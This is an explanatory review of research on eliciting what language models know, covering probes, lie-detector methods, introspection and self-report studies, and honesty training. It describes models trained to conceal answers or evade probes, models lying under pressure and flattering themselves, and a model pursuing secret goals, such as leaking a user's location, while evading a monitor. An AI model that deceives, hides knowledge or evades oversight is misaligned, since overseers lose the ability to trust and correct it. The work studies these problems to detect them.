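The researchers trained two probes on each of seven models. The "knowledge" probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, with an AUROC between 0.655 and 0.872. The "verbalization" probe predicted whether the model's response would treat the problem as solvable, with an AUROC between 0.831 and 0.937. On the license plate problem, the knowledge probe predicted that the problem was unsolvable, while the verbalization probe predicted that the response would treat it as solvable.

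The two directions overlapped only partly, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.255 to 0.647 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). Prompts also affected them differently. When the prompt told Gemma 4 31B that a problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe changed its verdict in 55.2% of cases, and only the knowledge probe did in 8.4%.

Steering could make a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model report that an unsolvable problem had no answer. At high strengths, it also made the model give up on roughly 60–80% of the solvable problems, until the researchers limited steering to positions where the knowledge probe's output exceeded 0.5. In Gemma and Llama, steering moved the activations as intended but had no detectable effect on how often the models gave up. For those two models, the experiment shows that the activations hold information about solvability,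 but not that this information affects whether the models report that a problem has no answer.

Probes also face the problem of the direct translator and the human simulator. If researchers train a probe on questions people can check, a direction for "true" and a direction for "what people would believe" fit the labels equally well. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of numbers the network has already computed, so it can't build its own model of human reasoning. But a network trained on human writing probably computes something about what people believe, and the probe could find that direction instead of the one for "true".

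### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test for this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They created 12 datasets and fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Because the models answered correctly without "Bob", the researchers could be fairly sure that the models had the knowledge in question.

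Probes were trained on prompts without Bob, where the model's answer matches the true answer, and tested on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. A probe that had learned to predict the model's answer would fail this test. In a harder version, the training questions were also easier than the test questions.

The probes usually found the true answer whatever answer the model gave, especially in the middle layers. The best method, which used pairs of inputs containing opposite answers to the same question, recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training ones. A separate method, which looked for unusual internal activity, flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

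This is encouraging because Bob resembles an evaluator with predictable false beliefs. But the fine-tuning taught the models to give either the true answer or Bob's answer depending on a single word, which may have kept the two answers unusually distinct. A model that had come to simulate its evaluators might not work out the true answer at all when it replies.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* repeated the design in 2024 on recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time and update an internal state as they go. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) extended the idea to more realistic kinds of concealment. The method comes from a forensic technique in which an investigator shows a suspect a true detail of the crime among several decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

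Dingeto showed models multiple-choice questions and recorded the activations **x** at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each option. On questions the model answered correctly when it had no reason to hide anything, the direction was:

**w** = average of (**x** for the correct option − average **x** for the wrong options)

For a new question, the option furthest along **w** appears to be the one the model represents as correct. As few as ten questions were enough to find a useful direction. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

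| Condition | Correct answer recovered | Same method on questions the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tells the model to deceive (eight models) | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Training teaches it to answer wrongly unless a trigger appears | 85% | 30% |
| Model answers correctly only with a password | 93% | About 30% |
| Safety training disrupts its processing of dangerous topics | 90% | About 30% |
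| Training removes the knowledge ("unlearning") | 39% | 35% |

The last row makes the others more convincing because unlearning shouldn't have reduced the probe's accuracy so much if the probe had learned to solve the questions itself. In a steering test, Dingeto added the direction to a wrong option, and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is small but shows the direction can influence the answer. A test that removed the direction did not establish that the model needs it.

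The experiments also showed that probe scores can mislead when questions have only two options. One probe scored 0.985 by detecting the false answer the model was about to give and choosing the other option. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on concealed ones, its score dropped to chance.

The models' outputs also revealed some of the concealment. In the password-locked model, a detector based on activations separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a detector based on the model's behaviour. In the model with disrupted processing, the figures were 0.85 and 0.86. Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which the behavioural detector could pick up. Activations have a larger advantage when a model conceals an answer confidently.

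A model can also learn to evade the probe. Dingeto trained a model to answer wrongly unless given a trigger, and to hide the signal the probe relies on. The probe then did no better than it did on questions the model didn't know, though the model still answered 71% of questions correctly when given the trigger.

### What counts as the model's answer

For models that nobody trained to conceal anything, the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers compare the probe with. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) studied an extreme case in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They paired each of 600 short logical arguments with one conclusion that follows and one altered so that it doesn't, then asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each conclusion followed.

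The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. A probe on the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.964, even though the researchers always tested the probe on a logical structure they had left out of its training.

Most of this information was already in the model's output. The researchers ranked the conclusions by the model's score for YES as the next word minus its score for NO, and this ranking had an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. But every difference was above zero, so the model always chose YES. The average difference was 4.6 standard deviations above that cutoff.

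Moving the cutoff raised accuracy to 81.0%, and so did placing it at the median score. Using the median requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, but it doesn't require labelled examples. Putting four solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, mainly by shifting the scores in the same way. Letting the model reason at length raised it to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. The probe improved AUROC by 0.076 over the output scores.

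This gain nearly disappeared in larger models of the same family.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the output scores | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in free text because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Counting those as wrong understates what the model knows. The probe still picked up a little information that the answers lacked. On the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged, the probe was right 63.4% of the time.

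Larger models may not always have a smaller gap between what their activations encode and what their answers state. In the experiment on unsolvable problems, the cosine similarity between the knowledge and verbalization directions was 0.473 in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.647 in a 30-billion-parameter one, but only 0.380 in the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Outside researchers can probe only models whose parameters are open, so this evidence doesn't cover the strongest commercial systems.

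Probes have a much larger advantage in some other comparisons. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction from wrong answers to right ones in the activations of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Choosing answers by this direction beat the models' own scores by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

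Those "own scores" measured how probable the model found the text of each answer, given the question, with each answer scored separately. This can underrate a correct answer with unusual wording, because the model spreads its probability over many ways of saying the same thing. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge may therefore result from the scoring method. A stricter comparison would show the model all the options and let it choose one by letter.

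*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that activations add little to a detector that uses information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, they raise its AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The gains are only 0.0016 and 0.0040 on a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, but the detector was already close to perfect there.

Asking a model to rate its own confidence can work much worse than using its output scores. Xia and colleagues asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could recognise a word from its definition. The ratings barely distinguished words the models could name from words they couldn't, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59 at best. Signals the researchers computed from the models had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.84. The two best signals, how much 20 sampled answers varied and the probability the model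 gave to its own answer being correct, came from outputs and beat a probe of the models' activations. The models therefore reported their confidence badly even though their outputs contained useful information about it.

### What the probe learns for itself

Labelled examples can help a probe find what a model knows, but they can also teach it which kind of answer a test counts as correct. The TruthfulQA results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this happened. A direction they found using school science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 52 points for a direction based on 50 TruthfulQA examples.

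The science direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points on a test of choosing the most natural ending for a passage. It also failed when used to choose among a model's own answers to trivia questions. Accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%, though always choosing the best answer would have given 46.7%.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that a probe trained to detect errors on one task works on another only if the two tasks need similar skills. This seriously limits training a probe on checkable questions and then using it on a new kind. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, give a possible reason. They found that a model's internal representation of the same fact can change with the wording, context or language of the question, even when the model first answered correctly. A probe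 trained on one form of question may therefore give wrong results on another.

Some probes carry over better. Dingeto's direction worked almost as well on other sets of multiple-choice questions as on the set it came from. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's activations could estimate an economic statistic more accurately than the language model's text answer, without any labelled examples of that statistic. In both cases the subject changed but the form of the task stayed the same, which is probably easier than moving from grammar to tone.

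A probe may also just detect which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with simple features of the prompt as predictors of whether an answer will be correct. Using activations improved accuracy over those features by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise. The paper points out that a model has to represent its decision to refuse a question, because it makes that decision itself, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. Xia and colleagues found that the average failure rate of five other models was a better predictor of whether a model would name a word than any probe on that model.

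Villuri and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to write their own conclusions. For models with 4 billion parameters, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness 12 to 13 points better than a probe did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize without a probe.

The researchers also tested how much of their probe's success on YES-or-NO questions came from judging the logic. When they removed the premises, the AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so the probe could often reject a false conclusion because it sounded implausible. Most of the probe's success did depend on the argument when the false conclusion only swapped the roles of the people or things in the true one. On those examples, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

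In a test that removed plausibility entirely, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had to follow an ant's moves on a grid and judge whether the ant ended at a given position. A position such as (−3, 2) is no more plausible than any other, and a probe that saw only the position scored 0.500. With two or three moves, the full probe scored 0.704 and the model's output scored 0.587. With four to six moves, which the model couldn't follow without writing out its reasoning, the probe scored 0.581 and the output 0.538. So the probe beat the output by a meaningful margin only when the model could do part of the task.

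### Recognising a fact before stating it

Researchers can also reveal knowledge that a model doesn't state by proposing an answer and asking the model whether it is true. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how the ability to verify facts develops separately from the ability to generate them. They invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating them, with no questions about the facts in training.

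Every model learned to verify the facts before it could generate them. With enough training, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, although it persisted throughout training in one small model. The training loss fell smoothly while the gap opened and closed, so developers wouldn't notice the gap from the loss alone.

The gap could also reopen when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's model, which lost many of the gene identifiers it had known before fine-tuning, might therefore still have recognised some of them.

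In a test on basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct proposed scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never on a final score. For a fairer comparison, suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model judges each proposal independently, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2.4%, both about 10%, and neither 17.6%. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve either ability overall, and smaller versions of the models had larger gaps between the two.

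A model that accepts one answer as true may also accept a conflicting one. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models stated only the new answer but accepted both as true. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a weaker form of this with music charts. They were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than a song that held the same chart position a week earlier or later.

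Verification can recover knowledge without access to activations, but only if someone proposes the right answer, and people may not know what to propose on the questions they most want a model to answer. Dingeto's method also needs the right answer to be among the candidates. Its free-form version draws candidates from the model's own samples, so it can't find an answer that the model never produces.

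### When a probe is the better reporter

A probe is most useful when training may have made a model's answers differ from what it represents internally. The clearest examples are models trained to hide answers. The results on planetary forces suggest that fine-tuning can cause a similar mismatch by accident, and probing the original model avoids this problem.

For ordinary questions put to a capable model, researchers should first try simpler methods, such as showing the options together, using the output scores, correcting the cutoff, letting the model reason, and asking it to verify proposed answers. If a probe still does better on a kind of question left out of its training, it has probably found information missing from the model's answers. Many of the reported gaps arose because the probe was given labelled examples and the model was not. For the elicitation proposal, the right comparison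 is therefore a model fine-tuned on the same examples.

A fine-tuned model can also answer open questions, which even a better linear probe couldn't do. If someone thinks to ask about mergers, a probe can indicate that one is likely, but it can't add that executives of the two companies have been in talks for a month.

Probes and fine-tuned answers may work best together. In Dingeto's tests, a detector that used both activations and behaviour outperformed detectors that used only one, with AUROCs of 0.93 for the password-locked model and 0.90 for the one with disrupted processing. If a probe and a fine-tuned model learned from the same human labels, their agreement is weaker evidence, because both could have learned what people believe. Probes trained without labels avoid this problem, but they can track another prominent feature of the text instead of its truth.

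## Training a model to report what drives its own decisions

Probes can show that a model's activations contain a fact, but usually not that the model relies on it. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying facts they can infer from a model's choices. For example, if a model chooses between many pairs of condos, researchers can estimate how much weight it gives to size and to natural light. They can then ask the model for those weights and compare its answer with the estimates. This measures both rows of Christiano's grid, using and reporting, on the same scale.

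The weights describe the model's own decisions, whereas Christiano wanted reports about things in the world, such as the merger. But the setting allows a clean test of whether training a model to report some of the factors in its decisions makes it better at reporting others.

### Choosing a condo for Macbeth

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional agents. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options for each agent differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave the agent five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute. The agent picks whichever option *o* has the higher score:

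score(*o*) = *w*₁*o*₁ + *w*₂*o*₂ + *w*₃*o*₃ + *w*₄*o*₄ + *w*₅*o*₅

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight on attribute *i* and *o*ᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for natural light and −50 for size, and ignore the other three attributes. Condo A's values are 0.9 for light and 0.8 for size, so it scores 72 − 40 = 32. Condo B's are 0.5 and 0.1, so it scores 40 − 5 = 35. Macbeth chooses B, which has less light but is smaller.

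Each model trained on 50 choices by each agent, or 5,000 in all. None of the examples stated a weight. The researchers then gave the models 50 new pairs per agent and used logistic regression to work out which weights best explained the choices:

*P*(model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁*d*₁ + … + β₅*d*₅))

Here *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two options on attribute *i*, divided by the attribute's range. If the model tends to choose the brighter of two otherwise equal condos, the fitted β for light is positive, and a stronger tendency gives a larger β. The fitted weights had a correlation of 0.84 with the random weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences fairly well.

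The researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and to report only the weight of each attribute, from −100 to 100. They asked in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't look back at their choices, and averaged ten reports per agent.

Both models could report their weights to some extent before being trained to do so. The researchers then fine-tuned them on correct reports for 50 of the agents, with one example per agent, and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped and averaged the results. They also trained the models to report on all 100 agents and then asked about 100 new ones, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The researchers had not instilled preferences for these new agents, so the models chose according to what they predicted each character would like.

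| Correlation between used and reported weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training on other agents' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences nobody instilled, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The models couldn't have guessed the instilled weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want a small condo as a large one. To check, the researchers asked the models for the same weights before the preference training. Those answers correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the fine-tuned models used.

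### How far the reporting carried over

This closely follows the protocol for testing a held-out kind of question. The models use the weights of all 100 agents, are trained to report half of them, and are tested on the rest. It mainly lacks a ceiling from a copy trained to report on the test agents themselves. The highest correlation researchers have found between the weights people report and the ones they use is about 0.80. The models' 0.75 compares well with that, though a human limit needn't apply to a model.

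But the jump from training to test was much smaller than the ones Christiano had in mind. The models practised on dozens of agents and always reported five weights on the same scale, so moving from condos to vacations changed only the subject of the question. Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the training helps a model report on anything other than this sort of decision, and in the online summary of their work, *Self-Interpretability* (2025), they wrote that it probably doesn't generalize very far yet.

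Some of the improvement could come from learning what sort of answer to give. Examples with random weights teach a model that it can report disliking things most people like, such as high ceilings. But that would help little with the preferences nobody instilled, which probably follow common sense, and reports on those improved at least as much.

### Why these preferences are easier to report than superhuman knowledge

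The training labels in this experiment penalise a model for simulating people. A person who knew nothing about Macbeth's random weights would guess that he likes large, bright condos, and a model that reported this guess would be wrong on many training examples. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to report what drives its decisions when the labels reward only that. In the elicitation problem, the labels reward the direct translator and the human simulator equally, and the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from such labels.

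The model's concepts also match human ones closely enough that it doesn't need a complicated translation between them. People and models both have words for square footage and noise, and the preference is only five numbers combined in a simple sum. People can also work out the correct answers by fitting a logistic regression to the model's choices.

The preference training may also have made reporting easier. While the model learns to choose small condos for Macbeth, it may separately store the statement "Macbeth dislikes large condos" and later recite it. Plunkett and colleagues call this "cached self-knowledge". The report would be accurate because the same training produced both the behaviour and the statement, even if the statement had no connection to how the model chooses. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) compares this to a person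 who has read that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The person can correctly say "I'm probably doing that now" without noticing anything about their own thinking.

The difference matters for questions nobody can check. A model can't memorize a correct statement about every future situation during training, but a report that depends on the process it describes is more likely to stay accurate in new situations.

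The instilled preference weights are random, so common sense can't explain the model's reports of them, but a statement stored during training could. No preference training took place for Jean Valjean's cereal, so the model can't have stored a statement that way. But it may use common sense both to choose and to report its preferences, in which case its reports would match its choices without any link between the two.

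### Reports that appear without any training to report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open-weight Qwen3 models so that they could examine the networks. They trained only on choices, never on reports, and adjusted only an adapter, a small set of parameters added to each layer. They used two measures:

- *Decision performance* is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the ones the researchers instilled.
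- *Faithfulness* is the correlation between the weights the model uses and the ones it reports.

The researchers saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter model during training. An early copy scored 0.82 on decision performance but only 0.25 on faithfulness, so it chose well but was poor at reporting what drove its choices. A later copy scored 0.92 and 0.83. Testing only the early copy would have suggested that this kind of training doesn't lead to accurate reports, when it needed to go on for longer.

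Smaller models learned to choose about equally well, but didn't recover in the same way. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report liking attributes that counted against an option when they chose. The researchers can't explain this, and ignorance wouldn't account for it, since it would give a correlation near zero.

A model's failure to report can also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, the model that got worse at listing its five forbidden ingredients didn't improve when the researcher added 20 training examples that listed them all. But when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish, the model correctly predicted 87.8% of its own decisions to include or avoid an ingredient. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient would have been right 77.4%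 of the time, and the best probe reached 83.8%.

### Knowledge that arrives too late

Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report a preference only if the network stores it early enough. A language model computes each word by passing information through its layers in order, and this one has 64. If a preference first enters the computation at layer 50, it can still affect a choice between A and B. But earlier layers can't use it in that pass, so if those layers turn preferences into stated numbers, the report won't reflect it.

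Several experiments support this. In one, the researchers switched off the adapter layer by layer, and half its effect on the model's choices and reports disappeared five or six layers earlier in the faithful copy than in the unfaithful one. So the preferences seem to have moved towards the start of the network as training went on.

The researchers also controlled where a 14-billion-parameter model could store its preferences by choosing which of its 40 layers to train. Training all of them produced poor reports, but training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made the reports much more faithful. Training only later layers gave a faithfulness of about zero or below, so the improvement didn't come just from training fewer parameters. This is the strongest evidence for the proposal because it shows the effect of changing where the preferences could be stored.

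In their last test, the researchers looked for signs that choosing and reporting rely on the same parts of the network. To make each of 32 pairs of models, they trained two small extra adapters for one new character, one on top of the early copy and one on top of the late copy. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the late copy reported faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the extra adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. This "attribution similarity" averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones.

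In the faithful models, contributions to both reporting and choosing peaked at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, contributions to reporting also peaked at layer 38, but contributions to choosing peaked at layer 49. To check that the estimates reflected real effects, the researchers kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

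Attribution similarity could be useful because it doesn't require anyone to understand or check the report. But so far it can only distinguish groups of models, not individual ones, since many faithful models had low scores. All the faithful models came from the late copy and all the unfaithful ones from the early copy, so the measure may partly reflect some other difference between the two copies. Within the early copy alone, characters with higher similarity got more faithful reports, but the correlation was only 0.20, and the low end of its margin of error was close to zero.

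The sudden improvement in reporting may be less general than the link between faithful reports and the layers where preferences sit. The researchers chose the training settings for the 32-billion-parameter model partly because those settings produced faithful reports. In Google's Gemma 4 models, faithfulness either rose with decision performance or stayed low. Only the 31-billion-parameter version became strongly faithful, and its preferences again sat in early layers.

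Letting the Qwen model reason in writing before answering also removed most of the early failure. The location account would explain this, because anything the model writes passes through the whole network again from the first layer. That account would also fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps models recall facts they have encoded but can't state directly.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of location in a different task. The researchers gave nine short sentences to OLMo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and artificially disturbed its activations for one of them. They then asked the model to identify that sentence. It was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance entered at the first layer and 37.7% when it entered six layers later. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

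A probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could report it. Early in the model's predictive training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The probe even beat chance in a network with random parameters, at 37.2%, so the disturbance is easy to detect. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model that passes this test may have no broader access to its own workings. The experiment also supports the location account only indirectly, because the model doesn't use the disturbance for anything and the same size of disturbance may have different effects at different layers.

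If the account is right, some failures to report have an ordinary explanation. A predictive model may work out a fact in its late layers, just in time to predict the next word. Fine-tuning on questions would then have to teach the model to compute that fact earlier or add new computation after it. Restricting fine-tuning to early layers is easy to try, but Atkinson and colleagues did this while teaching a model new preferences. When a model already knows a fact, that fact may be in layers that this fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

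### Could the model be reporting something else?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that many apparent successes at self-report have simpler explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on the model's internal states in a way nobody could work out from the input alone (privileged access), and the model must represent its own states as states (second-order computation). A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large would be accurate, but it wouldn't meet the second condition.

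Singh and colleagues applied these conditions to two well-known types of experiment. In one, researchers derive a label from a model's activations as it reads a sentence, show the model some labelled sentences, and ask it to label more. Simple classifiers that saw only the words matched or beat the model, so it could succeed without access to its own activations. When the labels had no connection to the meaning of the sentences, the model did barely better than always giving the most common label.

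In the other type of experiment, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Singh and colleagues also tested a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with the concept but the activations are left unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had seemed able to detect injections, often reported an injection in this condition too. They couldn't reliably distinguish the two conditions even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

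The experiment with Macbeth holds up much better. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, because random weights and separate conversations prevent the model from guessing the answer from the input. They and Plunkett and colleagues consider it still open whether the model meets the second condition. That condition matters less for eliciting knowledge, because a model can report that a merger is coming without representing its own belief about the merger. It matters more that the report depends on the information the model uses, and Atkinson and colleagues provide some evidence that it does in their faithful models.

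### A theory of AI models in general

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-reports about behaviour that matters more than choices about condos, such as giving in to pressure, lying and misusing tools. They measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, in each of many academic subjects. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject.

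They also put the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", to see whether asking a model about itself adds anything.

| What the prediction came from | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
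| The model on AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general, and other models' answers predicted its behaviour better than its own did. Seeing a record of its own past behaviour raised a model's correlation to 0.19, but a separate model given the same record reached 0.28. The one clear effect of naming the model as the subject was a more flattering answer. When given only a description, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

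On the tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policies, most of the measurable variation was specific to each model, so a lack of individual differences doesn't explain this result. Larger models were no better at predicting themselves, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small gain.

Blandfort and Pawar then fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before it. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between one Llama model's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.22. The average behaviour of other models also became a better predictor of the Llama model's behaviour, by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore come from the model becoming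 more like other models.

They also repeated a type of training from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which had found that models can learn to predict their own answers better than another model can. Each question is about a single response, such as what its second word would be. After the training, Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports about broader tendencies and its behaviour only went from 0.18 to 0.19. *Looking Inward* had also reported failures on more complex tasks and on tasks that differed from the training.

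Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation, which they haven't tested. When a model reads a prompt, its activations contain information about the response it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to an answer. But how often a model gives in to pressure (30% of the time, for example) can only be seen across many conversations. No single pass through the network contains that rate, so training can do little more than make the model memorise it.

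This could also explain why models are so much better at reporting the weights they use when choosing condos for Macbeth. A model has to apply those weights every time it chooses for him, so information about them is present in each decision. A model that buys shares because of a merger likewise has to use its knowledge of the merger in the purchase, so that knowledge should be more like Macbeth's weights than like a rate of giving in to pressure. The poor results on broad tendencies are therefore a weaker objection to Christiano's proposal than to asking a model whether it is safe.

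The objection is stronger against the result on preferences nobody had instilled. Plunkett and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-4o-mini's account of Jean Valjean's tastes predicts GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own account does. If it does, the rise from 0.46 to 0.71 could mean that training made the models better at describing tastes they share, or at putting common sense into numbers. The rise from 0.54 to 0.74 on instilled preferences is less open to this objection, since the weights were random and a model couldn't infer them from a general theory of what people or AI models like.

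None of these models had a reason to hide Macbeth's preferences either. Plunkett and colleagues concede that their training wouldn't help with a model that had already become deceptive and could fake honesty during training. Experiments on getting models to confess misbehaviour come closer to that case.

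## Training honesty in some settings and testing it in others

Researchers can give a model a reason to hide something, for example by telling it to keep a goal secret. They can then train it to be honest in one setting and test whether it becomes more honest in another. This resembles Christiano's proposed experiment, except that the researchers leave a kind of dishonesty out of training instead of a kind of question. Results from late 2025 and 2026 range from nearly complete transfer to very little, and much of the difference depends on exactly what the researchers trained the model to do.

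### Accuracy and honesty

An answer is honest if it matches what the speaker believes, even if it is inaccurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty in two steps. The researchers first ask a model a question neutrally and treat its answer as its belief. Then they put the model under pressure to say something else and check whether it contradicts its earlier answer.

Suppose the question is the capital of Australia, and the pressure comes from an instruction to please a particular client.

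| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate under pressure | Honest under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

A model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney is honest if it says so and lying if it says "Canberra" to please a client, even though an accuracy test would mark only the second answer correct. The benchmark tests 30 models on about 1,500 examples. Most leading models scored well on ordinary tests of truthfulness but still lied readily under pressure.

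A human simulator could get a perfect honesty score on this kind of test. If a perfect photo of the diamond covers the camera in the vault, the simulator says the diamond is there both when asked neutrally and under pressure, so its answers agree. The method assumes that a model reports its beliefs when nobody is pressing it, which the elicitation problem puts in doubt. Researchers can partly avoid relying on this assumption by giving the model a secret themselves, so they know what an honest answer would be.

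### From school questions to secret goals

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this and found the largest effect. They used each of 385 high-school questions in two short conversations. In one, the assistant answers correctly and says yes when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other, it gives a false answer and then admits it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on all 770 conversations, so it learned both to make mistakes and to admit them.

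They then gave the model tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, along with a secret goal and strict instructions not to reveal it. In one task, the model arranged travel for visitors to a conference but had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, they asked the model to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and one that it didn't.

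They scored the answers with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of admissions that are correct) and recall (the share of secret goals the model admits):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original model never admitted a secret goal, so its F1 was 0. After fine-tuning, its average F1 was 0.98. A model would get that score if it admitted 96% of its secret goals and never confessed to one it didn't have. False confessions were rare, at 0–1%, so the model hadn't just learned to always answer yes.

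The fine-tuned model also revealed what the goals were. The researchers split each goal into three details and counted a detail as revealed if it appeared in at least five of ten interrogations. By this measure, the fine-tuned model revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none. In a harder version, the researchers gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something. This made little difference on three of the four tasks.

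The training changed the model's reports, but the model completed its secret goals about as often as before and was just as good at evading a monitor, so developers would still have to act on its confessions.

These results warrant some caution because the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, where the model could read it while answering. Finding a fact that exists only in a network's parameters may be much harder. The researchers also had the fine-tuned model answer questions about tasks the original GPT-4.1 had carried out. The fine-tuned model detected secret goals almost as well as it had for its own tasks, though it revealed fewer details and the cover stories misled it more often. Much of the effect therefore doesn't depend on the model having information about its own past computation.

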